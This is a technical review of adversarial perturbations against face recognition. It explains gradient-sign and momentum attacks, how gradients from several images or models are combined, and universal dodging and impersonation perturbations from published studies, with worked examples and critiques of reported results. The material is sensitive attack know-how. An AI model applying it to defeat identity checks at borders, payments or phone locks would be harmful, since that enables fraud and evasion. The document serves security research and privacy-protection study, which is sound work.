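# Adversarial perturbations shared across images and models in face recognition

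## Face recognition, gradient signs and shared perturbations

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of face images to determine whose face they show. It is used to unlock phones, confirm the identity of payment customers, and check travellers at borders. Current systems rely on deep neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers that training fits to large collections of photographs. An adversarial perturbation is a small pixel change, often too faint for a person to see, that makes such a network misidentify the person in the picture.

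Most attacks compute a new perturbation for every photograph, as Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra observed in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020). A shared perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes for several photographs, several networks, or both. Someone who wants to keep their pictures out of face search would need only one pattern. A pattern that works on many known networks also has a better chance against an unknown one. But a pixel change that helps on one photograph or network can hurt on another. How much of the effect remains depends on the rule for combining these changes, and the rules discussed here all start from the same basic calculus.

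### From photograph to match decision

Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, divide a recognition system into steps. A detector finds the face, an alignment step rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall at standard positions, a network extracts features, and a matcher compares them with the features of another image. Alignment improves accuracy, and the survey cites a rise from 98.87% to 99.63% for the FaceNet model. It also matters for shared perturbations because it makes the same pixel cover roughly the same part of the face in every photograph.

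The features form the embedding, the list of numbers that the model computes from a face image. Write f(x) for the embedding of image x. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a robustness benchmark covering 15 ordinary models and two commercial services, scale every embedding to length one, so that only its direction carries information. Cosine similarity then measures how far two embeddings point the same way: 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles. Squared distance holds the same information, since

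‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖² = 2 − 2·cos(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

Two images match when their similarity is above a threshold or, equivalently, when their distance is below a corresponding threshold. Each model has its own threshold. Yang and colleagues chose the value that worked best for each model on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of face pairs. The resulting squared distances were 1.159 for FaceNet, 1.432 for ArcFace and 1.683 for MobileNet, equivalent to cosine similarities of about 0.42, 0.28 and 0.16.

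The other common way to set a threshold is to choose an acceptable false-accept rate, which is the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly matches. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the similarity that only 1% of those pairs exceed. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, used this method on 500 photographs, which form 124,750 pairs, and found that the threshold depends on how the photographs are cropped. For the MobileFace model it was 0.288 on aligned face crops and 0.402 on whole photographs. Whole photographs of different people share background and framing, so their embeddings lie closer together and the threshold has to be higher.

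During training, a face network commonly has a last layer with one output per person in the training set. The CASIA-WebFace collection has 10,575 people, mostly celebrities, and whoever stands in front of a camera later is probably none of them. The matcher therefore ignores the last layer and uses only the model's embeddings. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, Zhong and Deng (2020) paired 100 photographs with 100 photographs of other people and tried to make each of the 10,000 pairs match while changing no pixel by more than 10 levels on the 0–255 scale. They computed the perturbations on a model trained on VGGFace2 and tested them on a model trained on CASIA-WebFace. Pushing the image towards the training label that the first model gave to the other person produced a match in 31.92% of pairs, compared with 65.95% when they pushed the embedding directly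 towards the other person's embedding. The two models had different people in their last layers, and their embedding spaces seem to have had more in common than their label lists.

### Dodging and impersonation

An attacker may want either of two errors, dodging or impersonation. In dodging, the attacker alters one of two photographs of the same person until the distance between them exceeds the threshold, so they no longer match. Kilany and Mahfouz call this obfuscation. In impersonation, the attacker alters a photograph of one person until its distance from a photograph of a chosen other person falls below the threshold, so the two match. Experiments test the two separately. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019), for instance, used 500 same-person pairs per dataset for dodging and 500 different-person pairs for impersonation. The models had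 judged all these pairs correctly beforehand, so the perturbation caused any later error.

Yang and colleagues rate impersonation as harder than dodging, but their measurements with full access to the model are less clear. With a per-pixel limit and the iterative method described below, the median smallest change that flipped a decision was smaller for impersonation than for dodging on 14 of the 15 models. For ArcFace, it was 1.20 pixel levels for impersonation and 1.53 for dodging. The thresholds are a likely reason. Photographs of two strangers tend to start near a cosine similarity of 0, only about 0.28 below ArcFace's threshold, while two clear photographs of one person can start far above it.

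A threshold that is too low also understates dodging success, which counts similarities below the threshold, and overstates impersonation success, which counts similarities above it. Parlayıcı and colleagues found the same four threshold values in ten of the thirteen privacy methods they surveyed. On aligned crops, those values accept 0.79% to 2.04% of stranger pairs, not far from the intended 1%, but on whole photographs they accept 2.32% to 5.36%. When the researchers reran AMT-GAN, a published impersonation method, and corrected only the threshold, its success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1%.

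Making a photograph match a stranger does not necessarily stop it from matching the person it shows, or vice versa. A perturbed photograph can match both people because its distance to each is measured separately.

### The gradient sign step

Either goal amounts to raising some objective J(x). For dodging, J is the squared distance between the embedding of x and that of the reference photograph; for impersonation it is the same distance with a minus sign. Let g be the gradient of J at x: one number per pixel value, giving the rate at which J rises as that value rises. For a small perturbation δ, the first-order expansion is

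J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g·δ, where g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The term g·δ is the first-order gain. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, so every δᵢ must lie between −ε and +ε. Since each term of the sum involves one pixel value only, each can be made as large as possible on its own. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, where it is negative the best choice is −ε, and where it is zero the choice makes no difference. The best perturbation is therefore

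δ = ε·sign(g),

and its gain is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, written ε‖g‖₁. No other perturbation within the budget can beat it, because gᵢδᵢ is never larger than ε|gᵢ|.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this as the fast gradient sign method. The paper used digit and object classifiers, but the derivation holds for any differentiable objective. The paper also explains why changes too small to see can have a large effect. If the gradient entries have average magnitude m, the gain in the objective is ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixel values n while no single value changes by more than ε. A colour face crop of 112 × 112 pixels has 37,632 values. Random noise of the same strength has no such effect because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average.

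For a linear model, the expansion is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten threes from sevens. Changing each pixel by at most 0.25 on a 0–1 brightness scale raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Taking the sign of a gradient discards the sizes of its entries. This doesn't weaken a perturbation computed from a single gradient, because every pixel should move by the full ε regardless of how much it matters, but it can considerably weaken one computed from two gradients.

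A network is not linear, so the gradient changes as soon as the image does. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the one large step with many small ones and recomputed the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + s·sign(∇J(xₜ))).

Here s is the step size, and Clip pulls each pixel back to within ε of its original value and into the range 0 to 255. They moved pixels by one level per step and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. Repeated steps work better than a single step when the attacker has the model's gradients. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the median smallest per-pixel change for dodging ArcFace was 1.97 levels with one step and 1.53 with the iterative form.

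### Two kinds of transfer, and momentum

The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, whose gradients are available, and tests it on a target model. The two are the same model in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the target's gradients are unavailable, and the attacker has to hope that a perturbation that works on the surrogate also works on the target.

A perturbation shows cross-model transfer when it works on models that were not used to compute it, and cross-image transfer when it works on face images that were not used to compute it. Either can occur without the other. A pattern may fool five networks on one photograph and none on the next, or fool one network on many photographs and fail on other networks. A universal perturbation is meant to work on many images of any content, and Zhong and Deng credit Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with proving that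 such perturbations exist. A person-specific cloak has to work only on photographs of one person.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why perturbations transfer. To first order, a perturbation δ works on another model if its dot product with that model's gradient is positive and ε is large enough, even if δ is not the best direction for that model. Models trained for the same task learn similar functions, so their gradients tend to agree. The same reasoning applies to different images seen by one model. To test this, they trained twelve digit classifiers that differed only in their random seeds and averaged them. The averaged model had a 91.1% error rate under perturbations designed against all twelve classifiers, and 87.9% under perturbations designed against just one. These classifiers were near-copies of one network, whereas face recognition models can differ in design. Among such models,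 Yang and colleagues found that perturbations transferred well within families of similar architecture.

Momentum is an attempt to keep the strength of repeated steps without losing transfer. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argued that a single step underfits the surrogate, because it trusts the linear expansion too far, and that repeated steps overfit it, because they settle into peculiarities that other models lack. Their remedy is to accumulate the gradients in a running total v and to step along the sign of the total:

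vₜ₊₁ = μ·vₜ + ∇J(xₜ)/‖∇J(xₜ)‖₁,
xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + s·sign(vₜ₊₁).

The momentum decay μ is the weight given to earlier gradients. With μ = 0 the method reduces to the plain iterative form. With μ = 0.5 a gradient from three steps back counts for one eighth of the current one, and with μ = 1 all of them count equally. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts them on a common scale; Dong and colleagues did this because the raw sizes varied greatly from step to step. (Fusion decay, the weight that a running perturbation keeps when the next model's perturbation is mixed in, is a different quantity.)

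They tested the method on 1,000 photographs of objects, with ε = 16 and ten steps. The results below are for the three methods on the surrogate network, Inception v3, and on one unseen network, Inception v4.

| Method | Success on the surrogate | Success on the unseen network |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3% | 28.2% |
| Iterative | 100.0% | 22.8% |
| Iterative with momentum, μ = 1 | 100.0% | 48.8% |

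They also varied μ from 0 to 2 in increments of 0.1, and transfer peaked when μ was about 1. Adding iterations gradually lowered the transfer of the plain iterative form, while the momentum form continued to transfer well.

All of that concerns object classifiers. For face recognition, Zhong and Deng's experiments support the claim about momentum. Momentum with μ = 1 raised the impersonation rate in all twelve pairings of surrogate and target that they tried, by 0.6 to 20.9 percentage points. The experiments give less support to the claim about overfitting, because the plain iterative attack transferred better than the one-step attack in ten of the twelve pairings.

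### Interference between two gradients

Suppose one perturbation δ is applied to two images or used against two models. Each image or model has its own gradient g, and the first-order gain on it is g·δ. Interference is the effect lost on one image or model when its perturbation is combined with the other's. To first order, it equals the largest gain possible on that image or model alone, ε‖g‖₁, minus the gain from the shared perturbation, g·δ.

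Four pixels are enough to show it. Take ε = 1 and the gradients

A = (4, 1, 1, 1) and B = (−1, 2, 2, −3).

The table gives four candidate perturbations and what each one gains.

| Perturbation | Pixel changes | Gain on A | Gain on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of A | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Sign of B | (−1, 1, 1, −1) | −3 | 8 | 5 |
| Average of the two signs | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
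| Sign of the summed gradients | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 5 | 6 | 11 |

A's own step has no net effect on B, because the gains of 2 and 2 on the two middle pixels cancel the losses of 1 and 3 on the outer ones. B's own step causes a net loss on A, because it moves the first pixel the wrong way, and that pixel accounts for more than half of A's total possible gain.

Averaging the signs avoids harm to either side but leaves half of the pixels unused. The gradients agree in sign on the middle pixels, so the average keeps the full step there. On the outer pixels they disagree, and +1 and −1 average to zero. These disagreements are unequal, since on the first pixel A stands to gain 4 and B to lose 1, while on the last B stands to gain 3 and A to lose 1. Taking the signs discards these sizes, so the two sides cancel as if they were equal.

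Summing the gradients before taking signs takes their magnitudes into account. The sum A + B is (3, 3, 3, −2), so the perturbation follows the sign of A on the first pixel and the sign of B on the last. A loses a little on the last pixel and B loses a little on the first, but each gains more on the other pixel. The derivation of the gradient sign step applies unchanged with A + B in place of g, so no perturbation within the budget has a total gain larger than 11.

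Part of the interference is unavoidable. With separate perturbations, A and B could gain 7 + 8 = 15. On each pixel where the signs disagree, the best shared perturbation gains less than the separate ones by twice the smaller of the two magnitudes. This loses 2 on the first pixel and 2 on the last, reducing the total from 15 to 11. The further drop from 11 to 6 comes entirely from the rule of averaging signs.

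With more than two gradients, discarding magnitudes can move a pixel in the wrong direction, not just waste it. Suppose three images have gradient entries of −1, −1 and +10 at the same pixel. The average of the signs is negative, so the pixel moves down by a third of the budget, or by the full budget if the update uses the sign of that average. A full step down lowers the total by 8, while a full step up would have raised it by 8.

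Signs still have an advantage, because they do not depend on the scale of the gradients. Gradient magnitudes from different models may not be comparable, and the gradient with the larger scale can dominate a sum. Multiplying A by ten does not change which pixels matter to A, but it changes the sum to (39, 12, 12, 7). The sign of this sum is A's own step, which again gives B a gain of zero. The normalisation in the momentum method also removes the effect of scale, by dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values before adding. Whatever the scale of A, the result is roughly (0.45, 0.39, 0.39, −0.23), and its signs are again (1, 1, 1, −1). Normalising keeps the differences between pixels within each gradient, which determine the correct signs for the outer pixels.

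### From a gain to a changed decision

None of these gains means by itself that the match has changed, and the expansion is only reliable near the starting image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the idea that a network behaves linearly between an image and its gradient-sign counterpart. It found that the two lie in different linear regions, with markedly more bends along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The method still works, so this finding weakens the linear explanation of its success more than the case for using it. But it does mean that g·δ can be quite inaccurate once ε is large. Dong and colleagues saw a symptom of this when the one-step attack became less successful on its own surrogate at large perturbation sizes. In face recognition, the expansion gives no direction for dodging if the reference is the same photograph that is under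 attack, because the distance starts at its minimum of zero, where the gradient is also zero. The attacker then needs another photograph of the person, or a small random perturbation to start from.

The gradient also applies to one exact array of pixels, and the target may receive a different one. Parlayıcı and colleagues computed dodging perturbations with the momentum method, then shifted the positions at which the software samples the photograph by half a pixel of the resized image, without changing the scale or crop. The success rate on one model, IR152, dropped by 55.5 percentage points.

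Whether a perturbation changes the model's decision also depends on the match threshold. If the model treats every distance below 1.432 as a match, raising the distance between two photographs of the same person from 0.6 to 1.3 doesn't change the decision, but the same rise starting from 0.8 does. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured how weakly increases in distance are related to changes in decisions. At several perturbation budgets, they scored the same perturbed files twice, once after resizing the whole photograph and once after detecting, aligning and cropping the face as deployed systems do.

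| Budget ε | Dodging success, whole photograph | Success lost on the aligned crop | Average similarity regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 3.2% | 2.7 points | 0.030 |
| 16/255 | 59.6% | 22.2 points | 0.037 |
| 32/255 | 96.3% | 5.2 points | 0.028 |

The shift in similarity is nearly the same in every row, but the loss in success varies eightfold. At the smallest budget, hardly any photographs had crossed the threshold, and at the largest, most had crossed it by a wide margin. Only at the budgets in between were many photographs close enough to the threshold for a shift of 0.037 to move them back across it.

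A shared perturbation has to reach the gain needed to change the decision separately for every image and every model. If that gain is 6 in the four-pixel example, the sign of the summed gradients, with gains of 5 on A and 6 on B, succeeds on B but fails on A. It fails there even though it has the largest possible total gain and A's own step would have succeeded. If the required gain is 5, it succeeds on both, although the interference is still 2.

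## One perturbation for many faces

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built a shared perturbation by going through images one at a time. Whenever the perturbation was too weak to fool the network on an image, their algorithm added just enough extra change to fool it on that image. They tested the algorithm on object classifiers, which give each photograph one label from a fixed list. Later work on faces also sought one perturbation for many images but changed how much each image contributes to it.

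### The smallest fix, one image at a time

The algorithm starts from a perturbation δ of zero and goes through a set of training images in sequence. For each image xᵢ it takes these steps:

1. Check whether the model already gives xᵢ + δ a different label from xᵢ. If so, leave δ unchanged and go to the next image.
2. If not, find the smallest extra change r that makes the model change its label for xᵢ + δ + r.
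3. Add r to δ and project the result back into the perturbation budget. For a per-pixel budget, this means clipping every entry of δ to the range from −ε to +ε.

After each pass, the algorithm measures the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes under δ. The passes continue until the rate on the training images reaches a chosen target.

Step 2 does not use gradient signs. It minimises the Euclidean length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. On a linear model, the smallest fix is proportional to the gradient itself:

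r = c·g/‖g‖₂²,

where c is the gain still missing and ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the gradient. Take the gradient A = (4, 1, 1, 1) from the four-pixel example and suppose that the image needs a gain of 7. The smallest fix is about (1.47, 0.37, 0.37, 0.37), with the largest change on the most sensitive pixel. If ε = 1, clipping cuts the first entry to 1 and the gain to about 5.1. The image keeps its label, although the sign step (1, 1, 1, 1) would have gained the full 7, and further passes close the gap only slowly.

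The rule adds every fix at full strength and does not decay the running perturbation, though clipping can trim it. A later fix can therefore undo an earlier one, and the algorithm does not check for this until it returns to the earlier image on the next pass.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 object labels, and tested them on 50,000 others. With ε = 10 on the 0–255 scale, the fooling rate on the new photographs ranged from 77.8% to 93.7% across six networks. It was never more than 1.9 percentage points below the rate on the training photographs, so the perturbations transferred almost completely across images. Even a perturbation computed from 500 photographs, one for every two labels, fooled the GoogLeNet network on more than 30% of new ones.

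The sequential rule did much better than simple addition. For another network, CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also computed a separate perturbation for each image, summed them, and scaled the sum to various lengths. At a Euclidean length of 2,000, their universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of images. The sum fooled it on far fewer, and a random vector on 10%. The sum includes every image's perturbation even if the others already fool the network on that image, while the sequential rule adds only the extra change still needed.

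Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed universal perturbations to overlap between the directions that fool a model on different images. They computed the smallest perturbation that would fool the model on each of many images and found that most of these vectors lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images have. A random combination of the subspace's 100 main directions fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of images that had not been used to find the subspace.

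### Image order

The order of the images can change the result because each update depends on the perturbation built so far. Suppose δ has two pixels, each with a budget of 2. Image P's label changes once δ₁ + δ₂ reaches 2, and image Q's label changes once δ₁ reaches 2.

| Order | After the first image | After the second image |
|---|---|---|
| P, then Q | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Q, then P | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

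If the algorithm starts with P, the smallest perturbation that fools the model changes both pixels, and the algorithm must then change the first pixel by one more unit for Q. If it starts with Q, the perturbation for Q also fools the model on P, so the algorithm skips P. Either order produces a perturbation that works on both images, but the two perturbations differ.

Clipping is a second reason the result depends on the order of the images. Suppose ε = 10, the perturbation starts at 0, and two images require changes of +12 and −5 to the same pixel. Adding +12 first gives 10 after clipping, and adding −5 then gives 5. Adding −5 first gives −5, and adding +12 then gives 7. Images processed late in a pass also have an advantage, since no later change in that pass can undo the last one.

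Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five perturbations for GoogLeNet from different random orders of the same images. The patterns looked alike, but the cosine of the angle between any two was at most 0.1, which means they were at least about 84 degrees apart. They report that all five met the size limit and the target fooling rate, but they don't give a separate fooling rate for each order. Their results show that order changes which perturbation emerges, but don't show that some orders give much stronger ones.

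Dai and Shu (2019), in *Fast-UAP*, looked at how successive fixes reinforce or cancel each other. For two changes a and b at an angle θ,

‖a + b‖₂² = ‖a‖₂² + ‖b‖₂² + 2‖a‖₂‖b‖₂·cos θ.

If the running perturbation δ and the fix for the current image each have length 1, their sum has length 2 when they point the same way, about 1.41 when they are at right angles, and 0 when they are opposed. The 2016 algorithm ignores this angle, so a fix can shorten the running perturbation. Dai and Shu's algorithm considers the changes that fool the model on the current image and chooses the one closest in direction to δ. Later fixes therefore tend to follow the direction set by the first image. The algorithm shuffles the images before every pass.

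On seven object classifiers, with a limit of 10 levels per pixel, their fooling rates were on average about 9% higher than those of the 2016 algorithm. Their method also needed less time and fewer images to reach a given rate. The comparison doesn't show that direction alone caused these gains, because a change chosen for its direction is usually longer than the smallest one, and longer changes reach the limit faster.

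### What the 2016 cross-model results cover

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested each perturbation on the five networks not used to compute it. The table gives fooling rates on new photographs, with a row for each network used to compute a perturbation and a column for each network tested.

| Computed on | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
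| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 73.5% | 53.6% | 58.0% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 73.1% | 78.3% | 56.5% | 63.4% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.8% | 39.2% | 78.9% | 45.5% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 45.5% | 47.0% | 50.5% | 84.0% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 47.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

The VGG-19 perturbation fooled every other network on more than 53% of images. For the VGG-16 perturbation, the lowest rate on another network was slightly higher, at 55.8%. Transfer was not symmetric, as the VGG-19 perturbation fooled ResNet-152 on 58.0% of images, while the ResNet-152 perturbation fooled VGG-19 on only 45.5%. A perturbation's fooling rate on its own network also poorly predicted its rate on others. The VGG-F perturbation had the highest rate on its own network but one of the lowest on VGG-19.

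All six networks are object classifiers, and any change of label counted as a success in these tests. The researchers found that the perturbation made GoogLeNet assign most images to a few dominant labels. A face matcher compares embeddings and has no such labels, so the 53% figure is not an estimate of transfer between face recognition models.

### Impersonation with several photographs of the attacker

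An early measurement on faces was much less favourable to the attacker. In *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-Face, a network trained to name 2,622 celebrities. They wanted one perturbation that would make the network identify K photographs of the same attacker, with different poses and lighting, as a chosen victim. They added up the losses for the K photographs and a penalty on the perturbation's size, then reduced this total in small steps until the network identified every photograph as the victim.

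The sum gives each photograph equal weight, but the stopping rule is stricter, because one stubborn photograph keeps the perturbation growing after the others have succeeded. Li and colleagues measured the resulting noise as

σ = √(average squared change per pixel value).

If every pixel value moves by exactly ε, then σ = ε. In the example images, the noise became easy to see when σ rose above about 2.

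For one attacker and victim, the perturbation had σ = 1.75 for one photograph, 3.60 for two, and 7.89 for three, so each extra photograph roughly doubled the noise. The researchers then drew 100 identities at random, had them impersonate one another, and repeated the experiment ten times. Counting only perturbations with σ of at most 2, they obtained the following average success rates.

| Photographs sharing the perturbation | Success rate |
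|---|---|
| K = 1 | 39.9% |
| K = 2 | 2.28% |
| K = 3 | 0.6% |

Some decline is inevitable because all K photographs have to succeed. If two photographs each had an independent 39.9% chance, both would succeed about 16% of the time. Photographs of the same attacker aimed at the same victim should do better than that, but the measured rate was one seventh of 16%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from sharing one perturbation. The method does not guarantee the smallest possible perturbation, so a better search might have raised all three rates.

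Even these figures don't measure success on new photographs, because Li and colleagues scored each perturbation on the K images used to compute it. An attacker in front of a camera would present a different pose each time. Success rates also varied widely between pairs of people, which the averages don't show. With single photographs and σ of at most 1.5, the success rate was 10.4% for random pairs but 25.65% for pairs of young white men.

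The impersonation attack did not transfer to another network. Li and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet, an older object classifier, on the same celebrity photographs and showed it 10,000 perturbed images computed on VGG-Face. AlexNet gave most of them a wrong name, but never the intended victim's. The researchers do not describe these images as carrying shared perturbations, so the result concerns their impersonation attack in general. They also do not report AlexNet's error rate on clean photographs, so it is hard to say how many of the wrong names the perturbations caused.

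Two features of the method may explain the extreme result. The search stopped as soon as VGG-Face classified the face as the victim's, which left little margin for differences between networks. It also targeted the victim's label rather than the victim's embedding. In Zhong and Deng's experiments, targeting the embedding instead roughly doubled transfer between models.

### Following the hardest face

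Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, a framework for testing the robustness of face recognition systems, replaced both the sequence and the sum. They objected that the 2016 algorithm handles one image at a time and needs many iterations. They also noted that its smallest fixes do not suit printed stickers or glasses, where an attacker can make large changes in a small area. Their alternative takes a batch of N faces and looks for the perturbation that does best on its worst face:

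maximise over δ: min(J₁(δ), J₂(δ), …, J_N(δ)), with δ within the budget.

Here Jᵢ is the attack objective on face i, so a low value means the perturbation is not yet working on that face. In a dodging attack on a system that compares embeddings, Jᵢ is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the embeddings of the perturbed face and another photograph of the same person.

At every step, the algorithm computes Jᵢ for all N faces and selects the face k with the lowest value. It adds only that face's gradient to a momentum total, takes a step along the sign of the total, and clips the result.

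The published listing divides each gradient by the absolute value of the loss. This is probably a misprint, since the paper cites the momentum attack of Dong and colleagues, which divides by the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The example below divides by that sum.

The rule differs most from averaging when one face is an outlier. Take four ordinary faces with the gradient (3, −1), one outlier with the gradient (−1, 3), and a budget of 1. The five gradients sum to (11, −1), so averaging gives δ = (1, −1), which gains 4 on each ordinary face but loses 4 on the outlier, for a total of 12. The best worst-case perturbation is (1, 1), which gains 2 on every face, for a total of 10. Adding more ordinary faces would move the average gradient closer to theirs but leave the worst-case solution unchanged.

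Reaching that solution requires momentum. Assume all faces start with the same objective value, an ordinary face goes first in a tie, and the step size is 0.5. Without momentum, the first step goes to (0.5, −0.5), the outlier becomes the hardest face, and the second step returns to (0, 0). The perturbation then alternates between these two points forever. With μ = 1, it takes the following path.

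| Step | Face supplying the gradient | Momentum total | Perturbation | Gain, ordinary faces | Gain, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | (0.75, −0.25) | (0.5, −0.5) | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | Outlier | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | Outlier | (0.25, 1.25) | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Outlier | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The method combines gradients from different faces in the momentum total before taking the sign, which discards their magnitudes. Momentum therefore helps determine how the faces are combined, in addition to its usual role of steadying an attack on one image.

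Whether the worst-case solution is better depends on the gain each face needs. If every face needs a gain of 2, averaging succeeds on four faces and the worst-case rule on all five. If every face needs 3, averaging still succeeds on four, but the worst-case rule succeeds on none, because it reduces the gain on the easy faces to increase it on a face that cannot reach the threshold within the budget.

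Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, had already considered this problem for general image classifiers. They gave image i a weight wᵢ, required the weights to sum to 1, and shifted weight towards images with a high loss Fᵢ (in their notation, a high loss means that the attack is still failing). Placing all the weight on the single worst image, they warned, makes the procedure unstable and reduces how well it generalises. They therefore added a penalty of strength γ for departing from equal weights. For a fixed perturbation, as long as no weight would fall below zero, the solution is

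wᵢ = 1/K + (Fᵢ − F̄)/γ,

where K is the number of images and F̄ is their average loss. With two images whose losses are 3 and 1, γ = 20 gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45, γ = 4 gives 0.75 and 0.25, and γ = 2 gives 1 and 0. A very large γ amounts to plain averaging, and a small one amounts to the hardest-image rule in FACESEC. On CIFAR-10, a set of small object photographs, Wang and colleagues reported average improvements of 9.39% to 35.21% over the conventional attack, depending on the task. They did not test faces.

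### How FACESEC's success falls with batch size

Tong and colleagues tested dodging on five networks, using 100 test photographs, ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale and 40 iterations. They divided the photographs into batches of N and computed one perturbation per batch. The closed-set systems identify a face as one of 100 people seen in training. The open-set systems compare embeddings, with the threshold set to give a false-accept rate of 0.1%. Each cell below gives the closed-set rate followed by the open-set rate.

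| Network | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 94% / 100% | 86% / 89% | 31% / 81% | 15% / 53% |
| FaceNet | 100% / 100% | 100% / 2% | 80% / 2% | 21% / 2% |
| ArcFace18 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 96% | 64% / 79% | 8% / 46% |
| ArcFace50 | 100% / 100% | 80% / 91% | 37% / 75% | 5% / 47% |
| ArcFace101 | 96% / 100% | 91% / 68% | 24% / 68% | 3% / 41% |

On the closed-set systems, sharing a perturbation among five faces lowered the success rate only slightly, but sharing it among twenty cut the rate to between 3% and 21%. Four of the five open-set systems remained much easier to dodge with twenty faces, at rates of 41% to 53%. Tong and colleagues concluded that open-set systems are more fragile under every type of universal perturbation, but the FaceNet results contradict this. The success rate on FaceNet fell from 100% with one face to 2% with five and then stayed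 the same, which looks more like a failed run or a reporting error than a property of the network.

Part of the decline at N = 20 may come from the objective. The table counts successes across all faces, but the algorithm works only on the hardest one, which may be impossible to fool in a batch of twenty. The published tables include no run that averages over the faces in the same batches, so they don't show whether focusing on the hardest face helped. They also don't measure cross-image transfer, because each perturbation was tested only on the photographs in its own batch.

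The perturbation budget also made a large difference. Tong and colleagues tested a coloured grid on a face mask, with no limit on how far its colours could change. At N = 20, the grid still succeeded on 56% to 91% of faces for the closed-set systems and 92% to 100% for the open-set ones. Allowing larger colour changes seems to have made up for much of the conflict between faces, but it also made the pattern plainly visible.

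All these results are for dodging. Tong and colleagues wrote that effective universal impersonation was still an open problem and left it to future work.

### Universal perturbations for faces since 2021

Some later research reversed the roles of the images. *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition* (Amada, Liew and colleagues, 2021) perturbs a single face image to make it match many people. On one network, the image matched 99% of the tested identities, including people absent from the training data. The method does not provide a pattern that makes many different faces match one victim.

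Research on general image classifiers turned to how each step uses the gradients of many images. In *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that gradients from small batches tend to vanish, while large batches lead the search into poor local optima. Their method combines several small-batch gradients before each step, which improved generalisation on ImageNet. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) describes another approach, from 2022, which searches near each training image for a variant that is more effective for training. Despite the name "maximin", this search compares variants of one image, whereas FACESEC's rule compares different faces.

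The method in *Leveraging Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Frequency Band Filters Against Face Recognition* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct successor among those that use small, whole-image perturbations of faces. It divides the perturbation into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and uses a cosine transform to express each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. Three filters, for low, middle and high frequencies, determine how much of each pattern remains. Training alternates between the perturbation and the filters, so that the perturbation can use the frequencies that affect the network most while staying less visible.

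The objective pulls the embeddings of all training faces towards one target embedding. For impersonation, the target comes from a photograph of the chosen person. For dodging, it comes from an artificial image whose embedding lies far from that of an average face. Ordinary dodging has no shared target and only pushes each face's embedding away from its original position.

Zhou and colleagues also penalise the variance of the similarities to the target within a batch. Two faces with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two with 0.5 each, but if a match requires 0.3, the attack succeeds on only one face in the first pair and on both in the second. The penalty addresses the same weakness of averaging as FACESEC's rule, without basing the whole step on one face. Removing it lowered the dodging rate from 85.02% to 80.24% on one network and from 80.94% to 75.97% on another. Variance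 also penalises faces that are well ahead of the rest, so it can hold back easy faces.

The training set had 6,000 pairs of photographs and the test set had 2,000 other pairs, so the results measure transfer to new images. On two networks and two datasets, dodging succeeded in 78.55% to 85.02% of cases. In the same study, the 2016 method reached 71.15% to 79.05% with more visible noise, so the older method already achieved most of the newer one's success rate.

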